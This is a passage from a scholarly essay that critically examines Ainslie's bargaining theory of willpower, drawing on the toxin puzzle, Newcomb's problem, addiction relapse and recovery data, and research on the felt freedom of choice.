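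Kavka also offers a simpler explanation for the discomfort, which is that people judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act makes sense, and here the two standards conflict. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, then judged that action irrational. Ainslie reports that audiences stop having trouble with the problem soon after he explains his solution, and he counts this in the solution's favour. But people may accept a neat answer from a lecturer even if it doesn't describe how their own intentions work.

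The toboggan version also changes the task from forming an intention to feeling fear. Even a fifty-fifty chance of ending up on the toboggan might frighten the actor enough, whereas someone with the same chance of drinking Kavka's toxin would hardly pass the scanner's test for intention. Backing out might also embarrass the actor in front of the film crew, an outside incentive of the sort Kavka excludes. The story is more realistic than Kavka's, but it gives the actor more ways to succeed without staking his future credibility.

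Predicting that one will do something is different from intending to do it, even when credibility is at stake. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) separates the two by the kinds of reasons that bear on them. A person can use evidence to predict whether she will lose, just as she could for anyone else, but to decide what to do, she needs reasons for or against an action. The actor's history of losing his nerve is evidence that he won't do the run, while the damage to his credibility if he backs out is a reason to do it. Ainslie can accept this distinction, because in his theory a forecast influences a choice by changing what the person stands to lose. But if he accepts it, he can't say that an intention is only a forecast.

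### If no later intention mattered

Suppose the woman knows she will die tomorrow night and wants the million dollars for her children. She will have no later intentions whose credibility she could stake. On Ainslie's account, she can't win the money this way, although a woman with decades ahead of her might. If both women seem equally able to form the intention, something other than credibility must make it possible. Ruling out a reshoot doesn't test this, because the actor still has a lifetime of other fears to face.

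Ainslie might say that the dying woman would keep her word out of habit, because she had spent her life in situations where keeping it mattered. This habit could explain why she drank the toxin, but it would not give her the reason for drinking it that Ainslie's solution provides.

The problem also affects earlier intentions if someone knows exactly how many difficult ones she has left. She has nothing to stake on the last one, so she expects to fail at it whatever she does before then. That leaves her nothing to stake on the second-to-last, and so on back to the present. Ainslie's lecture game avoids this because nobody knows when it will stop. Most people also don't know which of their resolutions will be the last, so his solution can still apply to them.

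Ainslie says that hyperbolic discounting makes this kind of pledge possible, but the toxin problem doesn't require hyperbolic discounting. The woman's preferences never reverse, because she would always most like to have the money without drinking. Exponential discounters who expected the billionaire to return every year would have just as good a reason to protect their credibility, since each day of illness would help them earn another million.

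### Do plans explain it as well?

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) again starts from people's need to organise their lives by planning. The diner in his example could rationally refuse a second glass of wine partly because she would regret drinking it. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call this the no-regret condition and raise the question of whether it helps with the toxin case. The woman with the toxin can't meet the condition, because the money is already hers and drinking would only make her ill. Bratman's condition separates two cases that Ainslie treats alike, and it fits most people's first answer, that she has no incentive to drink.

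Other philosophers think she should drink. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that a person should judge a plan as a whole, by comparing her prospects under it with her prospects had she never adopted it. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so she can rationally intend to drink and then drink, even if she is dying. Edward McClennen also defends keeping to such a plan. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both.

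Gauthier's argument doesn't explain what would move the woman to pick up the vial once she had the money. Ainslie suggests a motive, but there may be others. In *Three other motivational factors*, a commentary on the theory, the philosopher Kent Bach (2005) objects to Ainslie's assumption that an option's power to motivate is proportional to its discounted reward. He says that three other factors can affect this power independently of the reward a person perceives. If so, the actor might keep his resolution without having staked enough reward on it. The toxin problem gives no clear reason to prefer credibility to such alternatives.

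### Newcomb's problem

Before midnight, Kavka's character also looks for evidence that earlier winners were those who drank the toxin, but finds none. Kavka borrows this idea from Newcomb's problem. In *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem*, Goldstein and Cave think the two puzzles have a similar structure, and that in both, no reasoning can resolve the person's quandary.

In Newcomb's problem, a person chooses between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both. He has already filled the boxes when she chooses.

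| Her choice | He expected her to take one box | He expected her to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Second box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

She gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the predictor has done. But if he is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box receive an average of $990,000, and people who take both receive an average of $11,000.

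Ainslie says people have a strong hunch that they should take only one box. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found this among students in 1992 and attributed it to magical thinking, in which people act as though a choice could cause what it only reveals. Ainslie suggests that people are treating the problem like an ordinary temptation, where a choice can cause an outcome as well as reveal it. The million dollars corresponds to the rewards a person expects from resisting her greatest temptation over the years, and the $1,000 to the pleasure of giving in today. The person predicts her own choices. If she resists, she learns that she can, and this makes her more likely to resist again.

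He applies the same reasoning to the Calvinist belief that God has already chosen whom to save. If only the saved can keep expecting to be saved, and that expectation moves them to do good, then their good deeds are evidence of their salvation, even when they do good to get that evidence. Doing good in order to feel saved would then not be self-deception, though it may look like it.

Ainslie's comparison may explain the hunch, but it doesn't show that taking one box is right. Resisting a temptation can improve a person's later choices, whereas nothing she does can change what is in the boxes. She could, without contradiction, take both boxes and still refuse a cigarette because of what smoking it would lead her to expect of herself. Ainslie himself says that a strategy realistic in a repeated game may not be realistic in a one-off game.

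The hunch is also less widespread than he implies. When Robert Nozick introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969, he reported that people divided almost evenly over it.

In *Models of preference reversals and personal rules*, Arló-Costa (2005) examined whether Ainslie's theory could solve Newcomb's problem, and compared the theory with other accounts that explain choice by the procedures people follow. He thought that these other accounts seemed at least as able to accommodate preference reversals. People might therefore learn to treat their choices as evidence about themselves even if hyperbolic discounting is not why their preferences reverse.

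### What such intuitions can show

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes the conditions for having an intention from the conditions for forming one rationally. A hypnotist, for instance, might give someone an intention that she could not have formed by reasoning. The same distinction matters for interpreting hunches. Someone who feels drawn to take one box may be wrong about the boxes, but her hunch can still be evidence that she is used to learning about herself from her choices. Even if people would drink the toxin to protect their credibility, that wouldn't show that they should drink it.

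These intuitions would be better evidence if researchers collected them systematically. Ainslie thinks a survey is worth the effort when many people may not share an intuition, when numbers would be useful, or when the expected answer sounds illogical. Researchers could tell one group that the woman offered the toxin has decades to live, a second that she will die the next night, and a third that her ability to keep intentions will stay the same whatever she does. If people's intuitions follow Ainslie's theory, more of the first group than of the other two should say she could sincerely intend to drink. People who reason as Gauthier recommends should give the same answer whichever group they are in. But the survey would show only what people think someone else could intend, and Ainslie's interviews suggest people are poor judges of how even their own willpower works.

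## What addiction, lapses and recovery show

Failures of willpower may show how it works, even in people who can't explain their own. Ainslie thinks relapse into addiction is the clearest evidence that resolve depends on what people expect of themselves.

Clinical observations can refute a sweeping claim. For example, one addict who stops overnight shows that bad habits don't always wear away gradually. But a case history can't show how common such recoveries are, or what caused that addict to recover. Clinicians also see a biased sample, because patients who keep relapsing come back, while people who give up drinking by themselves have no reason to visit a psychiatrist.

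### How one lapse becomes a relapse

When someone who has been abstaining gives in once, she often loses confidence that she can resist the next temptation, and may stop trying. The psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon called this the abstinence violation effect. Ainslie cites descriptions of it in drinkers, smokers, dieters and binge eaters. His theory explains it easily, since it holds that people resist temptation to avoid losing this confidence, and after a lapse they have less of it to lose. But Marlatt and Gordon explained it differently. They proposed that the person blames the lapse on a lasting weakness in herself and feels too guilty and helpless to keep abstaining. That explanation doesn't require hyperbolic discounting or bargaining.

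Many recovering alcoholics believe that a single drink sets off an irresistible physical craving. Ainslie replies that when experimenters gave alcoholics either alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same, their craving depended on whether they believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they had. In a similar experiment in 1973, Marlatt and colleagues found that people drank more when they thought their tonic water contained vodka, whether or not it did. This was equally true of social drinkers and alcoholics, and neither group was trying to abstain, so they had no vow to break. Such results are evidence against a purely physical trigger, but they don't show that lost confidence causes the craving.

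The evidence on whether dieters overeat after a lapse is mixed. In a 1975 experiment, Peter Herman and Deborah Mack found that dieters ate more ice cream after drinking a milkshake than after drinking nothing. But when Janet Tomiyama and colleagues (2009) had people record what they ate in daily life, dieters did not overeat after breaking their diets.

Research on smokers comes closer to testing Ainslie's theory. Saul Shiffman and colleagues (2000) asked people who were quitting each day how confident they felt. After a first lapse their confidence fell and became less stable, and low confidence predicted a full relapse even after the researchers allowed for how much people had smoked. Lost confidence may have caused these relapses, or the smokers may have noticed that their cravings were getting stronger and correctly predicted that they would relapse.

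If Ainslie is right, believing that one lapse leads to ruin should help a person before a lapse and harm her afterwards. In the earlier numerical example, resisting meant giving up 15 units, and the later choices were worth 22.7. Someone who expects to keep her rule 90 per cent of the time if she resists, but only 10 per cent if she gives in, would lose 18.2 units of expected value from later choices by giving in. That is more than 15, so she resists. Someone who takes lapses less seriously, and expects to keep her rule 40 per cent of the time after giving in, would lose only 11.4, so she gives in. If resisting a stronger temptation meant giving up 20 units, both would give in. The person who feared ruin could then expect only 2.3 units from her later choices, while the other could expect 9.1.

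### Giving up in one situation

A person who has failed in one setting has a reason to treat that setting as an exception, so that the failure doesn't reduce her confidence elsewhere. Ainslie (1999) gives the examples of someone who decides she can't help panicking when she speaks in public, losing her temper with incompetent clerks, or smoking after meals. He calls such a setting a lapse district, after the districts where Victorian cities tolerated vice because they lacked the political will to suppress it. Once she has stopped trying there, she expects to fail, so she has no confidence to stake on resisting. The behaviour then seems automatic.

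A drinking binge can serve the same purpose, because sickness and exhaustion limit it. The drinker can keep strict rules while sober and treat being drunk as an exception. The exception may then extend to other impulses. She may be cruel or unfaithful only when drunk, especially if other people blame the alcohol.

Conditioning also predicts that failures will cluster in particular situations. If someone has smoked after thousands of meals, finishing a meal may be enough to make her crave a cigarette, and laboratory studies have repeatedly found that reminders of smoking increase craving. So these clusters don't favour Ainslie's theory. His theory also predicts that people who blame a lapse on its setting will keep more of their self-control elsewhere. Marlatt and Gordon would expect this too, because they thought a lapse does most harm when a person blames it on something that affects her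 whole life. To separate the theories, researchers would need to test whether people draw the boundaries around their lapses where they most need an excuse or where they have smoked most often.

### Lapses that people fail to notice

Ainslie compares someone who has broken a rule to a country that has threatened war if a certain thing happens, and then sees it happen. The country can avoid both fighting and losing credibility if it appears not to have noticed. Similarly, a person who overlooks her own lapse can enjoy the forbidden pleasure without losing confidence in her rule. Ainslie thinks people learn to overlook lapses by trial and error, because it makes them feel better, and don't realise they are doing it. His examples are money that disappears despite a strict budget and people who "eat like a bird" but gain weight.

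People do misreport what they eat. In 1992 Steven Lichtman and colleagues studied ten obese people who believed they couldn't lose weight however little they ate, and found that on average they reported about half of what they had eaten. They may have been protecting a rule, but they may also have misjudged portions, forgotten snacks or wanted to make a good impression. Bénabou and Tirole's economic model also allows people to forget their lapses, so Ainslie's theory isn't the only one that predicts misreporting.

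Ainslie suggests that in extreme cases people protect their rules by dissociating, losing access to the memory of what they did in another state of mind. He cites surveys that found dissociative disorders in 39 per cent of 100 patients treated for substance abuse and 41 per cent of 265 male veterans in a similar programme. But he admits that these figures don't explain the connection. Trauma could cause both problems, and he also cites a study in which 59 per cent of women in a drug rehabilitation programme had post-traumatic stress disorder.

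### When rules become compulsive

A rule can also succeed at the expense of a more important long-term goal. The philosopher Jon Elster joked that he wished he didn't like cream cake, because he was vain enough to want to be slim, but also wished he were less vain. If his vanity is what he will regret most in the end, a diet helps him resist cake but works against what he most wants in the long run. He may stick to the diet anyway because he can count slices of cake but not acts of vanity.

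Ainslie thinks this is how people become misers, or so careful that they avoid every risk. They adopt the rules that are easiest to enforce, which are not always the most beneficial. "Save every penny" leaves less room for excuses than "spend what you will be glad to have spent". He supports this with experiments by Richard Herrnstein and colleagues, in which taking more money now reduced what people could earn later. When taking the larger payment made later payments smaller, most participants noticed and became more patient. When it made later waits longer in a game of fixed length, they tended to keep taking it and earned less overall. Most switched once Herrnstein pointed out the delays. The experiments show that people neglect losses they aren't keeping track of, but not that they make rules about the ones they notice.

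In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, Ainslie (2016) adds that someone who relies heavily on rules feels burdened by how much seems to depend on every small decision. Missing an exercise session might make her doubt that she can stay off cigarettes.

His main clinical example is anorexia, which he suggests may begin when someone finds a severe diet worthwhile because it ends a history of overeating. Not everyone with anorexia has that history. Joanna Steinglass and colleagues found in 2012 that people with anorexia were unusually willing to wait for larger sums of money, as they might be if they applied strict rules to everything. But when members of the same group tested patients again after they had regained weight, the difference had disappeared, so starvation may have caused it. The psychiatrist Timothy Walsh has proposed that the dieting persists as an ingrained habit, which would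 not require a rule.

### The father who stopped smoking at once

In 1970 the psychologist David Premack described a man who went to collect his children from a library in a rainstorm and found that he was out of cigarettes. He could see the children coming out into the rain, but he drove on to buy cigarettes. Then he realised that he was a father who would leave his children in the rain for a cigarette. The thought humiliated him, and he stopped smoking.

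Smoking a cigarette had become evidence about what kind of person he was, though he had learned nothing new about its effect on his health. In Ainslie's terms, he had more at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that he had tried to quit so often that he expected to keep a new resolution 30 per cent of the time if he refused the next cigarette and 10 per cent if he smoked it. If the other figures are the same as in the earlier example, he risks 4.5 units by smoking and gains 15, so he smokes. Now suppose that being a father who puts his children first is worth 60 units to him, and that smoking would make him 20 percentage points less sure that he is one. That adds 12 units to his stake, raising it to 16.5, so he refuses. Having refused once, he has more confidence the next time.

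But he had just caught himself failing, and the abstinence violation effect would lead us to expect such a discouraging discovery to make him give up trying. Ainslie can explain either outcome, depending on whether the man sees a new way to prove himself or only more proof that he is weak, but his theory doesn't predict which it will be. A simpler possible explanation is that smoking came to remind the man of his shame, so he no longer enjoyed it and had little temptation left to resist.

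Sudden decisions to quit are common. Robert West and Taj Sohal (2006) found that almost half of smokers' most recent attempts had begun as soon as they decided to stop, without planning. The odds of lasting at least six months were 2.6 times as high for these attempts as for planned ones. People may have forgotten many brief, unplanned attempts that failed, which would exaggerate the difference. The survey suggests that Premack's smoker was not unusual in quitting suddenly, but it does not suggest that others quit for the same reason.

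### How most addicts recover

The psychologist Gene Heyman also uses Premack's story, but draws a different conclusion. In *Aspiration fuels willpower* (2021), he points out that recovery from addiction is the most studied example of willpower. He concludes that people recover because they want a better identity and a more comfortable life, not because they bargain with their future selves.

His argument starts from how many people recover. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a large American survey to estimate the chance that someone who becomes dependent on a drug will eventually stop being dependent.

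| Drug | Lifetime chance of remission | Time for half to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 83.7% | 26 years |
| Alcohol | 90.6% | 14 years |
| Cannabis | 97.2% | 6 years |
| Cocaine | 99.2% | 5 years |

These estimates depend on people's memories, and the survey missed anyone who had already died of an addiction. Remission also doesn't have to mean abstinence. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that addiction usually lasts for life. Ainslie accepts that most addicts quit without therapy, and agrees with Heyman that addicts can still respond to motives.

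Recovery rates are a problem for Ainslie's account of how people get trapped. He holds that repeated failures can leave an addict "bankrupt", meaning she can no longer think of any resolution she would believe. If this were the usual course of addiction, people addicted for many years should be less likely to recover in the next year than people addicted for a few. But Heyman reported in 2013 that the yearly chance of recovery was about the same however long people had been dependent. Ainslie could answer that the growing harm gives long-term addicts new reasons to stop, which offset their loss of confidence. Even so, the finding suggests that bankruptcy is not the usual outcome.

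Not everyone needs a bright line to recover, either. Deborah Dawson and colleagues (2005) surveyed Americans who had been dependent on alcohol at some time before the past year. Of these, 18.2 per cent were now abstaining and 17.7 per cent were drinking at low-risk levels without symptoms. The moderate drinkers may have been keeping to strict limits, but they could take a drink without losing control.

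Evidence that identity drives recovery comes mainly from what former addicts say. The sociologist Patrick Biernacki interviewed people who had given up heroin without treatment, and many described taking on a new identity, or returning to an old one, that didn't fit with using drugs. Such accounts are better evidence of what mattered to people in hindsight than of what caused them to stop, partly because someone may describe herself differently as a result of recovering.

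Ainslie replies that Heyman has misread him. He agrees that a person's idea of who she is can motivate her, and says good character may be among the most important things she stakes. But she has to defend that idea against each temptation, because an addict who wants to be a reliable mother can always plan to become one tomorrow.

This reply makes the two views compatible, but it doesn't show that bargaining is necessary. A woman with a new job and a child might find drugs less attractive than her new life, even when she considers only the evening ahead. Remission figures can't distinguish her from someone who stakes her identity on every choice. Researchers would have to ask people who recover whether they still feel tempted, and whether they fear that using the drug once would undo their recovery.

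Ainslie thinks that someone who has lost all trust in her resolutions can recover it by starting small. Alcoholics Anonymous tells members to stay sober one day at a time. A woman who has often sworn to quit drinking for good, and failed, may still believe that she can manage today, and each success gives her a little more self-trust that she would lose by drinking. Ainslie also uses this idea to explain why punishment often fails. She needs a reason to trust herself, but lawmakers who have never been in her position assume that she needs more pressure to quit.

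### Emotion and personal history

In *Once More, with Feeling! Reply to Ainslie* (2017), the neuroscientist Marc Lewis draws on his own past addiction. He finds that bargaining describes the inner debate better than any other idea, both in what he wrote during those years and in what he hears from people trying to quit. His testimony is useful because many of the people Ainslie interviewed didn't recognise the process in themselves. But Lewis already knew and admired the theory when he reread his notes, so it may have shaped what he saw in them.

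Lewis complains that Ainslie concentrates on how people reason about choices and neglects what they feel. Desire narrows an addict's attention until she can hardly think beyond the present. Shame and defiance also affect how she responds to her own promises, in ways that depend on her past. Lewis asks his clients whether the voice that speaks for their future is scornful or kind. He thinks people may cooperate with a forgiving voice when a harsh one would make them rebel or despair.

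Ainslie's model is compatible with part of this. After a lapse, forgiveness might preserve the confidence a person needs for her next attempt. But if she expects in advance to forgive herself, she has less to lose by giving in. So the model implies that the timing of forgiveness matters, whereas Lewis's point is about the tone of the whole relationship.

Monterosso raised a related objection in 2021. He imagined two people addicted to opioids who could each order heroin for delivery in an hour. One is in severe withdrawal now. The other feels fine but knows she will be in severe withdrawal when the heroin arrives. If temptation depends only on the drug's value on delivery, discounted for the delay, both should be equally tempted to order it. Monterosso thought the one already suffering would probably be more tempted, which would mean that preferences can change with emotional state as well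 as with delay.

Ainslie largely concedes the point. He notes that arousal can make people more impatient for unrelated rewards, as when sexual arousal makes men less willing to wait for money. But he denies that emotion forms a separate decision-making system, because its effects still have to compete with every other motive. He also rejects the claim that stress dissolves resolve, since marathon runners and firefighters rely on resolve to keep going. These replies defend the claim that emotions work through motivation, but they don't explain why one person responds to shame by trying harder and another by drinking, an explanation Lewis wanted the theory to include.

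### Can a strong will make someone less free?

Ainslie attributes both the strength of the will and the experience of freedom to self-prediction, yet a person can have one without the other. A woman with anorexia may resist hunger more reliably than most people resist anything. If Ainslie is right about her, she may also be unable to relax her diet when she wants to, because she sees every extra mouthful as the start of a collapse in her self-control. An addict who has lost all confidence in her self-control is stuck for the opposite reason, because she has no expectation of staying sober to weigh against the drug.

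Unpredictability, the first of Ainslie's requirements for a free choice, doesn't distinguish these cases from healthy self-control. The woman with anorexia and the defeated addict are far from the threshold where choices become hard to predict, but so is Premack's father once he is sure he will never smoke again. Few people would say he was freer while he was still struggling.

Unlike the woman with anorexia, he has a rule that serves something he still values when he thinks about his life as a whole. He could probably also change it if he found a good reason to. She may see that her rule is harming her and still be unable to replace it, because "eat what you need" is much harder to enforce than a fixed limit. Some compatibilists say freedom requires this ability to respond to reasons, which people could have even if determinism were true. It is not one of Ainslie's three requirements. If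 he added it, he would have to accept that people can become less free by getting better at keeping their resolutions.

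## Does self-prediction explain the feeling of initiative?

Ainslie attributes both willpower and the experience of freedom to the same feedback process, which he calls chaotic. Experiments with snacks and studies of relapse provide evidence about willpower. But a process could help people refuse snacks without making them feel that they start their own actions, so the feeling of initiative needs a separate argument.

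### From a guess to a choice

Ainslie makes his case with the dieter whose forecasts change while she is deciding. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The dieter guesses that she will resist, which gives her more to lose by eating. Then she notices a possible excuse, her confidence falls, and she has less to lose.
2. Each guess about what she will do has therefore changed her incentives for doing it, and her next guess has to take the change into account.
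3. When the alternatives are closely matched, these changes can matter more than any incentive she started with. Neither she nor anyone else can read off her choice from a list of the incentives that existed beforehand.
4. The changes come from her own attempt to work out what she will do, which is part of willing. She is therefore taking part in the choice, not just passing on the strongest motive.
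5. When she feels that she starts the action herself, she is noticing something that really happens.

The first two steps restate Ainslie's theory of resolve. The third develops the philosopher Tomis Kapitan's suggestion that choices are unpredictable because people can't consciously add up their motives. Ainslie proposes that they can't because the total changes while they are adding.

An observer could still work out what the dieter would do if he also knew how readily she revises her guesses and that she was about to think of an excuse. Ainslie accepts this, saying that earlier causes strictly determine the outcome, "but recursively rather than linearly". The third step is therefore sound if it concerns what people can tell from rewards and delays. The last two steps, which concern initiative, are harder to defend.

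### Chaos or a tipping point?

Ainslie took the idea of feedback from James Garson, who had suggested that choice is a chaotic process. In a thermostat, feedback cancels any change, and in a nuclear chain reaction it amplifies change in one direction. Ainslie says Garson had in mind a third kind, in which one output can send the next in a completely different direction. There was no obvious example in psychology, so Ainslie proposed self-prediction. He later described a recovering alcoholic who notices that she is putting off some unrelated task. She takes this as a sign that her will is weaker than she thought, becomes less confident that she will stay sober, and may end up drinking. Because something so small can shift such large motives, Ainslie says the will has an element of chaos "in the technical sense".

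In that sense, a process is chaotic if it stays within limits, never settles down, and keeps magnifying small differences in where it started. A standard example is the logistic equation, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result. Two starting points that differ by a thousandth soon have nothing to do with each other:

| Repetitions | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 |
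|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

The dieter's confidence doesn't behave like this. In Ainslie's theory, more confidence gives her more to lose, which makes her more likely to resist, which gives her more confidence. If higher confidence now always leads to higher confidence next time, and nothing else changes, her confidence can only rise steadily or fall steadily until it settles. The process has two stable outcomes, separated by the threshold for resisting. Two dieters who start with nearly equal confidence will end up in nearly the same place unless they start on opposite sides of that threshold.

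It could become chaotic if too much confidence made her careless. Khan and Dhar's experiments suggest that this can happen, since students indulged themselves because they expected to do better next time. Her next forecast would then rise with her confidence up to a point and fall beyond it, as in the logistic equation. But chaos would also require a steep fall and many revisions of her forecast, and someone deciding about dessert may revise it only three or four times before the waiter leaves. The excuse that occurs to her near the tipping point may be just a passing thought, and it would count as chaos only if the feedback produced it.

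Direct evidence of chaos in human behaviour is limited and concerns a different sort of task. In 1993 Neuringer and Voss reported that people could produce sequences of responses resembling those of the logistic equation. A reply titled *On Chaotic Behavior* called the demonstration interesting but argued that the equation was not a convincing model of the participants' behaviour.

Psychologists who study the mind as a dynamical system use the term "attractor" for a state the mind tends to return to. According to In-Mind's *The Ghost in the System*, when neither an attractor nor the situation constrains people, a random thought can send them in very different directions. The dieter is in that position only near the tipping point. Once she has moved away from it, feedback makes her easier to predict.

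Ainslie can explain why close decisions are hard to foresee with a tipping point alone, without full chaos. But a tipping point explains only why close decisions are unpredictable, and people also feel free in many decisions that aren't close.

### What "inside the will" adds

Weather systems and pendulums can be chaotic without having free will, and Kane objected that choosing chaotically might feel like having a seizure. Ainslie answers that the feedback runs through the person's own tentative choices, which makes her "a participant in her motivational weather". He contrasts two people at a buffet. One decides how much to take based on how hungry she is and when she will next eat. The other restricts her eating, so she has to estimate whether the amount on her plate looks like a lapse, knowing that the prospect of a lapse may make her hungrier. Ainslie says the second person's attention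 turns from the food to an inner dialogue, which should make her choice unpredictable and give her a feeling of agency.

The restricted eater can say what she was weighing, and a good reason could have changed her mind, neither of which is true of a pendulum or a seizure. This is a better way to distinguish her case than saying only that the feedback happens inside her, since seizures also happen inside a person.

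Still, feedback from a person's predictions about herself isn't enough to produce the feeling of initiative. An insomniac predicts that she will lie awake. The prediction makes her anxious, and the anxiety keeps her awake, which makes her more certain that she won't sleep. This feedback takes place in her own mind, yet she doesn't feel that she is starting anything. Ainslie could reply that falling asleep isn't a choice, while a dieter's prediction changes her motives for an action she can take or refuse. But that reply makes the feeling of initiative depend partly on acting from motives, which people also do when they aren't predicting their own behavior.

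The buffet example may even count against Ainslie. Someone who takes the pasta because she likes pasta seems to be acting as freely as anyone, while the restricted eater may feel that she has to check each choice against her diet. If Ainslie is right, the restricted eater should have the stronger feeling of agency. Researchers could ask both kinds of eater, at the same buffet, how strongly they felt that they had initiated the choice themselves.

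If the dieter's confidence simply rises when she remembers her successes and falls when she spots an excuse, her guesses about what she will do are responses to evidence, and she doesn't start them any more than she starts her hunger. She would still be what Ainslie calls a throughput, though one with a feedback loop. He would point out that she also takes a more active part, because she "tries out ways of framing her choice", for instance as a test of her diet or as a special occasion, and discards the framings she can't believe. But in his theory she learns to do this because it is rewarding, as she learns everything else. He can therefore explain what trying out a framing consists of, but he can't claim that it adds something her motives didn't produce.

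The philosopher David Velleman gives the forecast a larger role. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains his view with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Velleman thinks that Tamsin, like any agent, wants to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. Believing that she will do one or the other therefore gives her an extra motive to do it, which may tip the balance. Either belief would make itself true, so she can adopt either without being wrong, whatever the evidence suggests. In Velleman's view, her decision is that belief, and she feels free because the evidence doesn't force one belief on her. Holton sums up the theory in a handout, *Free Will XV*, by saying that people have epistemic but not metaphysical freedom, meaning that more than one description of the future would be correct if they affirmed it, even if only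 one future is possible.

Fernandes objects that Velleman relies on an apparent ability to believe things at will but doesn't explain it. The objection doesn't apply to Ainslie, because his dieter can't believe whatever she likes. Her record and the quality of her excuses limit what she can expect of herself. But for the same reason, Ainslie can't borrow Velleman's explanation of why the outcome seems to be up to her.

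Predicting oneself can also look like the opposite of taking the initiative. A dieter who thinks "I'll probably eat it" treats her choice as something that will happen to her. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, considers the related charge that people who reason from predictions of their own voluntary conduct evade responsibility for it. He replies that people are imperfect and have to manage themselves, which seems to require considering how they are likely to go wrong. That is a good defence of the dieter who keeps her freezer empty. It shows that forecasts can help someone who takes the initiative, but not that making them gives her the feeling of taking it.

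### Choices with nothing at stake

Tamsin's choice between bed and book may involve no resolution. The same goes for William James's choice between two streets, most restaurant orders, and deciding on impulse to ring a friend. People ordinarily feel that they start these actions themselves.

Ainslie extends his theory to such choices in two ways. First, he says that once people notice that their present choices predict their later ones, this is likely to influence even choices outside any resolution, under names such as force of habit or being true to oneself. Second, he grants that many predictable choices feel free, and says the crucial factor is the person's belief that her choice depends on self-prediction, "in whatever way she has come to represent this process to herself". That covers Premack's smoker long after he has stopped wavering. But it also changes the explanation, because a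 belief about self-prediction could produce the feeling of initiative when no self-prediction is going on.

In *Phenomenal Abilities* (2013), Deery, Bedke and Nichols tested how people experience very small choices. They recruited participants from the United States and elsewhere through an online marketplace for short paid tasks, and asked them to attend to what deciding was like. Some imagined steering a sled left or right at a fork. Others chose which charity would get 50 cents, or which of two buttons to press for a possible bonus of 5 cents. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether it felt as though they could choose either option.

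The researchers then taught those who agreed what determinism means, calling it by the neutral name "causal completeness", and tested whether they had understood. In each of these versions, between 27 and 41 people said whether determinism would conflict with how the choice had felt or with their having been able to choose differently. The exact wording of the question varied between versions.

| Decision | Felt that they could choose either | Average agreement that there is a conflict (1 to 7) |
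|---|---|---|
| Steering an imaginary sled | 31 of 33 | 4.93 |
| Two tree charities, imagined | 38 of 42 | 5.60 |
| Two tree charities, real money | 39 of 42 | 5.78 |
| A tree charity or a children's cancer charity, real money | 43 of 50 | 5.85 |
| Two buttons | 44 of 47 | 5.34 |

People probably had no resolution at stake when they chose between two similar buttons. In the version where they chose between giving to trees and giving to children with cancer, 90 per cent of the 40 people who went on to the question about determinism gave to the children, yet all 40 had said they felt able to choose either. So a choice can feel open when it has no bearing on a person's self-control, and also when almost anyone could predict it.

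However, Deery and colleagues asked only whether people felt able to take either option (openness), not whether they felt that they had started the action (initiative). Ainslie could say that pressing a button feels open but involves very little initiative, but he would need evidence that people can feel one without much of the other.

Other explanations of felt openness apply to all these choices. Fernandes favours accounts based on ignorance, developed from the work of Kapitan and Isaac Levi, in which a person's options seem open partly because she doesn't yet know which one she will choose. Tamsin meets that condition without predicting anything about her future evenings. *The Experience of Free Agency* (Deery and Nahmias 2023) describes Oisín Deery's explanation, which starts from the way people plan. To compare options, a person imagines what would follow from each, treating her own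 choice as a variable she can set to any value and ignoring whatever causes would normally fix it. Her options feel open because she has to represent them as open to compare them.

Neither theory covers struggle in much detail, but Holton (2009) supports Ainslie on this point. In *Determinism, Self-Efficacy, and the Phenomenology of Free Will*, he argues that one source of the experience of free will is the impression that keeping a resolution takes effort. His evidence is indirect. In some experiments, people were more likely to cheat after reading a text defending determinism. Holton suggests that they had confused determinism with fatalism, the idea that trying makes no difference, and so had lost faith in their own efforts. This support has since weakened. Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments and found that such texts can slightly reduce belief in free will, but found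 no good evidence that they change behavior.

Holton calls effort only one source of the experience. His lecture handout *Free Will V* quotes Samuel Johnson, who thought you could be no surer of any conclusion than that you can "lift up your finger or not as you please". Lifting a finger doesn't involve self-control. If Johnson's example is typical, self-prediction can explain at most what is distinctive about choosing when tempted.

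### Does the feeling come too late?

Some scientists have used movements as simple as Johnson's to argue that the feeling of initiative is false. In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Participants then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity called the readiness potential, which the researchers averaged over 40 movements. It began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but participants reported first wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts such actions before the person is aware of deciding.

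Later work has undermined that conclusion. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed that random fluctuations in brain activity could produce the same pattern. In their model, activity drifts up and down until it happens to cross a threshold, and the person then moves. Averaging the recordings backwards from the moment of movement produces a gradual rise, because they include only the occasions when activity reached the threshold. In the model, the early part of the rise is not a decision, and the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, no earlier than the wish that Libet's participants reported.

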